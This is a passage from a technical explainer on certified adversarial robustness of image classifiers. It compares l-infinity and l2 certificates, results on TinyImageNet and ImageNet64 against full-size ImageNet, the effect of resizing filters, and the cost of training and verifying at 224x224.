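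If the 64×64 datasets behave the same way, the newer methods would lose much of their lead at larger radii, including tuned MTL-IBP's nine-point lead over tuned IBP on TinyImageNet. This is plausible, but two radii on one dataset are weak evidence. On handwritten digits, Mao and colleagues found the same spread across the six methods, 0.31 points, at radii of 0.1 and 0.3. But those accuracies are all above 93%, which leaves little room for differences at either radius.

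The CIFAR-10 results also do not show at which radius the methods would converge on 64×64 images. On CIFAR-10, CC-Dist's certified accuracy falls by 46% from 2/255 to 8/255. If a fourfold increase in radius had the same effect on the 64×64 datasets, the best certified accuracy would fall to about 17% on TinyImageNet and 8% on ImageNet64. The actual drop would probably be steeper, since attacks at 1/255 succeed on a larger share of correctly classified images in these datasets than attacks at 2/255 do on CIFAR-10. With accuracy that low, the methods might score about the same even if some are better than others.

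The ranking of the methods could also change with the radius. On CIFAR-10, SortNet beats the best ReLU networks at 8/255 but not at 2/255, and De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at the larger radius. Nobody seems to have tested whether SortNet also beats the best ReLU networks on TinyImageNet at 4/255.

The most useful type of bound also depends on the radius. In an appendix to *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi and colleagues describe CIFAR-10 at 2/255 as a special case where training purely on linear bounds gives lower errors than IBP, although it usually does worse in other settings. The search by Kaulen and colleagues supports this, since the settings selected for CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 kept a substantial weight on the linear bounds until the end of training at 2/255 but reduced it almost to zero at 8/255.

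### Why ℓ∞ and ℓ2 radii can't be compared directly

Some certified results on TinyImageNet use ℓ2 radii, which aren't directly comparable to ℓ∞ radii. An ℓ2 radius limits the total length of a change to the image, while an ℓ∞ radius limits the change to each pixel value separately. LipNeXt's 35.0% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 therefore doesn't necessarily beat MTL-IBP's 30.67% at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, even though its accuracy and radius are both numerically higher.

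Within an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, an attacker can change one value by 36 grey levels, or 36² = 1,296 values by one level each, but not all 12,288 values by one level. Within an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, an attacker can change every value by one level but cannot change any value by two. Neither ball contains the other, so neither certificate implies the other.

Converting between the two radii is possible but loses a lot. For an image with d pixel values, the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε fits inside the ℓ2 ball of radius

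ε√d.

For 64×64 colour images, √d is about 111. An ℓ2 certificate at 36/255 therefore implies an ℓ∞ certificate at only about a third of a grey level (36/111), a change too small to store in an ordinary image file. Conversely, an ℓ∞ certificate at 1/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 1/255.

An ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of 111/255, or about 0.435, to cover the whole ℓ∞ ball at 1/255 on the 64×64 datasets. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) uses the same 0.435 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The figures agree because CIFAR-10 images have a quarter as many pixel values, which halves √d and cancels the doubled radius. By ℓ2 length, the usual ball on the 64×64 datasets is therefore as large as the smaller of the two CIFAR-10 balls, and 4/255 would correspond to 8/255 on CIFAR-10. This weakens the objection that 1/255 is unusually easy, although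 ℓ2 length may not be a good measure of how hard a ball is to certify.

The methods are also specialized to ℓ∞ perturbations. IBP starts from an interval for each pixel value, which describes an ℓ∞ ball exactly. The smallest set of intervals containing an ℓ2 ball of radius 36/255 allows every value to change by up to 36 levels at once. Mao and colleagues point out that at an ℓ2 radius of 1, which is common in randomized smoothing, the intervals cover the full range from black to white and the bounds become meaningless.

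Mao and colleagues compared their CIFAR-10 results with those of a recent smoothing method. At an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, the smoothing method's best certified accuracy was 51.98%, while MTL-IBP reached 64.41%. At 8/255, the smoothing method reached 14.57% and MTL-IBP 35.41%.

### The case for a small radius

Changes of one grey level are enough to defeat an unprotected classifier, as they did in the PGD attack on Gowal and colleagues' ordinary ImageNet64 network. A certificate at this radius therefore rules out attacks that would otherwise succeed on almost any photograph.

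Larger radii also lower accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, the standard accuracy of De Palma's CC-Dist networks is 26 points lower at 8/255 than at 2/255. At 16/255, the best network in Shi and colleagues' appendix has 36.65% standard and 24.48% certified accuracy, on a dataset with only ten classes. On ImageNet64, the best standard accuracy is already only 28.62% at 1/255. At a much larger radius, every method might certify too few images for the benchmark to distinguish between them.

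These guarantees have limited practical value because small differences in exposure or ordinary JPEG compression often change pixel values by several levels. A somewhat larger ℓ∞ ball would not solve this entirely. De Palma warns that certified accuracy at a fixed radius does not generally guarantee robustness to other kinds of change. When Mao and colleagues tested networks on corrupted digits and CIFAR-10 images, those with certified training handled blur, noise and pixelation better than ordinarily trained networks, but handled changes in brightness and contrast worse.

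Researchers could keep 1/255 as the main benchmark and also verify the same networks at 2/255. Any image certified at 2/255 is also certified at 1/255, so the verifier would only need to check the images it has already certified at 1/255. That is about 3,100 of the 10,000 TinyImageNet images for the best MTL-IBP network, and about 7,000 of the 50,000 ImageNet64 images for CC-Dist. Some networks may do reasonably well at 2/255, since Kaulen and colleagues found that training at a larger radius than the test radius was among the most important changes for MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet.

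## What 64×64 images leave unknown about full-size ImageNet

ImageNet photographs vary in size, but most networks take them at 224×224 pixels, which is 12.25 times as many pixels as in ImageNet64. A certificate for a shrunken photograph usually covers the original too. It is much less clear whether the same training methods would work for a network that takes the full-size image directly.

### Longer perturbations

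For an image with d values, the corners of the ℓ∞ ball lie at an ℓ2 distance of ε√d from its centre. This distance is the same for the 64×64 datasets as for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but much larger at full size:

| Images | Values per image | Radius | Distance to a corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32×32 | 3,072 | 2/255 | 0.43 |
| TinyImageNet and ImageNet64 | 12,288 | 1/255 | 0.43 |
| ImageNet at 224×224 | 150,528 | 1/255 | 1.52 |

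At the same radius, a corner of the ℓ∞ ball is 3.5 times as far from the center in ℓ2 distance at 224×224 as at 64×64, because each side of the image has 3.5 times as many pixels. The distances between photographs grow too, so this doesn't make the problem 3.5 times as hard. For example, replacing every pixel with a 2×2 block of identical pixels doubles both the ℓ2 distance between any two photographs and the distance to the corner.

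Shrinking a 224×224 image to 64×64 by averaging neighbouring pixels reduces the ℓ2 length of any perturbation by a factor of at least 3.5, so a length of 1.52 becomes 0.43 or less. Some perturbations almost vanish, such as a checkerboard pattern that raises one pixel by a grey level and lowers the next by the same amount.

A network that reads the full-size image has this protection only if it learns to average. Suppose a wall's brightness rises by 7 grey levels per pixel at 64×64. At 224×224, the same gradient is spread over more pixels and rises by only 2 levels per pixel. An attacker with a radius of 1/255 can raise one pixel by one level and lower its neighbour by one, which erases the difference between them at full size but leaves 5 of the 7 levels at 64×64. Higher resolution therefore gives the network more detail but also gives the attacker more to exploit, and which effect is larger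 is not clear from this arithmetic alone.

### When a certificate covers the original photograph

Shrinking replaces groups of pixels with weighted sums Σ w_j x_j, where the weights w_j add up to 1. If an attacker changes each original value x_j by at most ε, the new value changes by at most

ε · Σ |w_j|.

If no weight is negative, Σ |w_j| is 1, so the change is still at most ε. Every perturbed version of the original photograph then shrinks to an image inside the 64×64 ball, so a certificate for that ball also holds for shrinking the photograph and classifying the result.

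This argument fails for filters with negative weights, which some programs use to keep edges sharp. With the weights (−0.1, 0.6, 0.6, −0.1), an attacker can raise the two middle pixels by ε and lower the two outer ones by ε, which changes the result by 1.4ε. Applying such a filter first along the rows and then along the columns can increase the change to 1.4²ε = 1.96ε. A 64×64 certificate at 1/255 would then guarantee robustness only to full-size changes of about half a grey level, which is less than an ordinary image file can record.

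The choice of filter therefore matters. Chrabaszcz and colleagues compared six filters from the image library Pillow when they made ImageNet64. Four of them (nearest, box, bilinear and Hamming) have no negative weights, while bicubic and Lanczos do. Accuracy was similar for all of them except nearest, which copies single pixels and did worse. The rest of their experiments used the box filter, a plain average. Gowal and colleagues made their own 64×64 images in 2018 by averaging over pixel areas, which also involves no negative weights. TinyImageNet's filter doesn't seem to be documented. The dataset also stores its shrunken images as JPEG files, and JPEG compression can enlarge a small change, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

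Rounding causes no problem at a radius of 1/255, which is one grey level. Image files store whole grey levels, so a program has to round each average. If two averages differ by at most one level, so do their rounded values, provided that the program always rounds halves in the same direction. For instance, 100.4 and 101.3 become 100 and 101. Rounding can enlarge smaller differences (100.4 and 100.6 also become 100 and 101), so the argument works only for radii that are a whole number of levels.

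Cropping causes no problem either, because it discards pixels without changing the others. The 2018 network used only the central 56×56 pixels of each image (9,408 values), so its certificates hold however the discarded border changes. Chrabaszcz and colleagues stretched photographs to a square, which only means that the averaging covers different distances horizontally and vertically.

ImageNet64 has the same 50,000 validation photographs as full-size ImageNet. If De Palma's copy was made with the box filter, CC-Dist's certified accuracy of 14.12% also applies to the original photographs at 1/255.

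However, shrinking images to 64×64 doesn't make the classifier more robust to ℓ∞ attacks. If the ℓ∞ ball around the 64×64 image contains an image the classifier misclassifies, an attacker can usually produce it by changing all the original pixels in each block by the same amount.

### How much accuracy low resolution costs

The classifier cannot use information that the averages discard, which limits its accuracy. Chrabaszcz and colleagues reached 67.7% on ImageNet64 with ordinary training, 16 points below the 83.9% of a leading full-size network from 2018, and later full-size networks have done better. The full-size network also had a newer design, so resolution does not explain the whole gap. Better design alone can make up for a large loss of resolution. At 32×32, the best network from 2017 reached 59.0%, almost the same as the 59.3% that AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012, reached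 with about 50 times as many pixels.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues also trained networks of similar size at several resolutions, which comes closer to isolating the effect. Converted from errors, the standard accuracies are below, with the number of weights in millions (M) in brackets:

| Resolution | Smallest network | Small network | Medium network | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 | 23.0% (0.42M) | 33.4% (2.3M) | 40.1% (8.9M) | not tested |
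| 32×32 | 32.0% (0.44M) | 43.1% (1.6M) | 54.6% (9.5M) | 59.0% (37.1M) |
| 64×64 | 37.7% (0.44M) | 50.2% (1.6M) | 60.5% (6.2M) | 67.7% (37.6M) |

Going from 32×32 to 64×64 adds 5.6 points for the smallest network, 7.1 for the small one and 8.6 for the large one. The networks for larger images also have more layers, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but it suggests that a network needs enough capacity to benefit from extra detail. Certified training seems to use up much of a network's capacity, so certified networks may gain less from higher resolution than ordinary networks.

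CC-Dist's standard accuracy of 28.62% is lower than every figure in the 64×64 row, including the one for a network with fewer than half a million weights. It is also below the 33.4% that an ordinary network with 2.3 million weights reached at 16×16, where each image has only 768 values. Low resolution can't be the main reason certified networks classify so few photographs correctly, because ordinary training reaches an accuracy 39 points higher with the same 64×64 images.

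A robust classifier may need more detail than an ordinary one because it can't rely on faint patterns that an attacker could erase. Measuring how much resolution matters for robust classifiers would require a certified training experiment that varies only resolution, and no such experiment appears to have been published.

Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also released the whole dataset at 16×16 and 32×32. With the box filter, certificates at all three resolutions would apply to the same original photographs at the same radius, so the certified accuracies would be comparable. Training CC-Dist at 64×64 took De Palma about four days on one graphics card. At 32×32, with a quarter as many pixels, it should take about one day.

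Training a network on full-size images would be worth the extra computation if certified accuracy rose substantially from 16×16 to 32×32 and again to 64×64. If it barely changed, researchers could use smaller images with little loss of certified accuracy. Chrabaszcz and colleagues found that the best learning rates for ordinary training hardly changed between 16×16 and 64×64, so a certified training method might not need complete retuning at each size.

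### Training and verifying at full size

The number of neurons in a convolutional network grows in proportion to the number of pixels, so CNN7's convolutional layers would have 12.25 times as many neurons at 224×224 as at 64×64. Training keeps values and intervals for all of them in memory. In 2020, IBP training of CNN7 used about 7 GB for 100 images cropped to 56×56, so the same batch at 224×224 would need about 114 GB. At the speed of De Palma's training runs, a run that takes four days at 64×64 would take about seven weeks at 224×224 on one card. A group with many cards could meet both the memory and time requirements.

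CNN7's fully connected layer is a bigger obstacle, because each of its 512 neurons takes input from every value in the last convolutional layer. At 224×224, each neuron would have 1.6 million inputs, and the layer would have 822 million weights. Under the usual Kaiming initialization, the layer and its ReLU would widen the intervals by a factor of about 715, compared with 102 on CIFAR-10. The 2021 initialization prevents this growth, but it also weakens the ordinary signal by the same factor.

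Extra layers could shrink the image before it reaches the fully connected layer, but interval bounds get looser with depth. Mao and colleagues found that widening networks improved certified accuracy but deepening them did not. They also showed that interval bounds lose precision when linear layers compress many values into few, so a full-size network that narrows too quickly would be hard to certify.

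A better option may be a first layer that divides the image into separate 4×4 patches and computes 64 values from each. This reduces 224×224 pixels to 56×56 positions, so the later layers would be no larger than those of a network for 56×56 images. Because such a layer can average each patch, the network could in principle do at least as well as one that shrinks the image to 56×56 first. Training the network could then show whether any of the finer detail is useful.

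Verification would also take longer. Image size affects the search only indirectly, because branch and bound splits on ambiguous ReLUs rather than pixels. If the same share of ReLUs remained ambiguous, there would be about 12 times as many to split. Each bound would also take about 12 times as much computation, so the verifier would examine far fewer cases within the time limit, and more images would time out and count as failures.

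De Palma's slowest verification run on ImageNet64 took about 12 days, or 21 seconds per image. If the larger bounds alone made this 12.25 times as slow, a full-size run would take almost five months on one GPU. The 600-second limit per image would shorten the run somewhat but cause more timeouts. A random sample of 1,000 images would take only about three days and give a margin of error of about two points for a certified accuracy near 14%.

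All of these figures are for networks that process the full-size image throughout. If a network first averages the pixels down to 64×64, that step takes almost no computation, and the rest of the verification is the same as for ImageNet64.

### Existing certificates at full size

Researchers have already certified some networks on ImageNet without shrinking the photographs to 64×64, but with different guarantees.

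VNN-COMP, an annual contest between neural network verifiers, has included VGG-16, an ImageNet network that takes 224×224 images. The verifiers have to prove claims about individual photographs, and some tasks allow only a few pixels to change. These tasks test whether a verifier can handle a network of this size, but they don't provide a certified accuracy to compare with the ImageNet64 results.

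Randomized smoothing scales to full-size images more easily because it only needs to run the network, not compute bounds inside it. Hu and colleagues write that the chance of a wrong guarantee is usually below 0.1%, which they consider too high for security-critical uses. Lowering that chance requires running the network on more noisy copies of each image. Certification already takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image, so most papers test at most 1,000 images.

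Hu and colleagues' own network, LipNeXt, gives deterministic ℓ2 guarantees. Each block multiplies the values at every position by orthogonal matrices, which preserve length as rotations do, moves some values to neighbouring positions, and takes the absolute value of others. None of these steps can increase the ℓ2 length of a change, so the margins on the original image directly determine how large a change the prediction can withstand. As with SortNet, certification takes a single run of the network.

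The shifts replace the usual convolutions because a shift preserves lengths. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with the image edges wrapped around, preserves all lengths only if its filter has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only move the image and possibly flip its sign. Other filters would shorten some differences between images, which would reduce the margins that the certificates need.

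The main results on ImageNet compare as follows:

| Method | Radius | Certified accuracy | Type of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-Dist after averaging to 64×64 | ℓ∞, 1/255 | 14.12% | Deterministic |
| LipNeXt | ℓ2, 36/255 | 41.2% | Deterministic |
| LipNeXt | ℓ2, 1 | 22.4% | Deterministic |
| An older smoothed network | ℓ2, 1 | 33% | Probabilistic, for the majority vote |

The two LipNeXt results come from separate two-billion-weight networks, with standard accuracies of 57.0% for the smaller radius and 41.0% for the larger one. An earlier deterministic network with 51 million weights had certified 14.2% at radius 1, so deterministic certification of ImageNet has improved considerably. Part of the improvement comes from network size. On 400 of ImageNet's classes, quadrupling LipNeXt's width raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%.

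None of the ℓ2 results in the table implies an ℓ∞ certificate at 1/255. If LipNeXt takes the usual 224×224-pixel images, its certified ℓ2 radius would need to be 1.52 to imply one.

Some images may well reach a radius of 1.52, since Hu and colleagues trained the network for radius 1 using radii of up to 1.5. They don't report the share of images that do, but it must be below 22.4%. If it is above 14.12%, LipNeXt beats CC-Dist at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255.

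The TinyImageNet results suggest that this route gives up much, but not all, of the certified accuracy. LipNeXt certified 18.0% of the images at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255, slightly less than the 111/255 needed to cover the ℓ∞ ball. That is about as good as the best ℓ∞ training in 2021, but far below the 30.67% that Kaulen and colleagues reached in 2026 by retuning MTL-IBP. On ImageNet, LipNeXt has a lower record to beat and a network eight times as large. One run over the validation images would show whether it beats that record.
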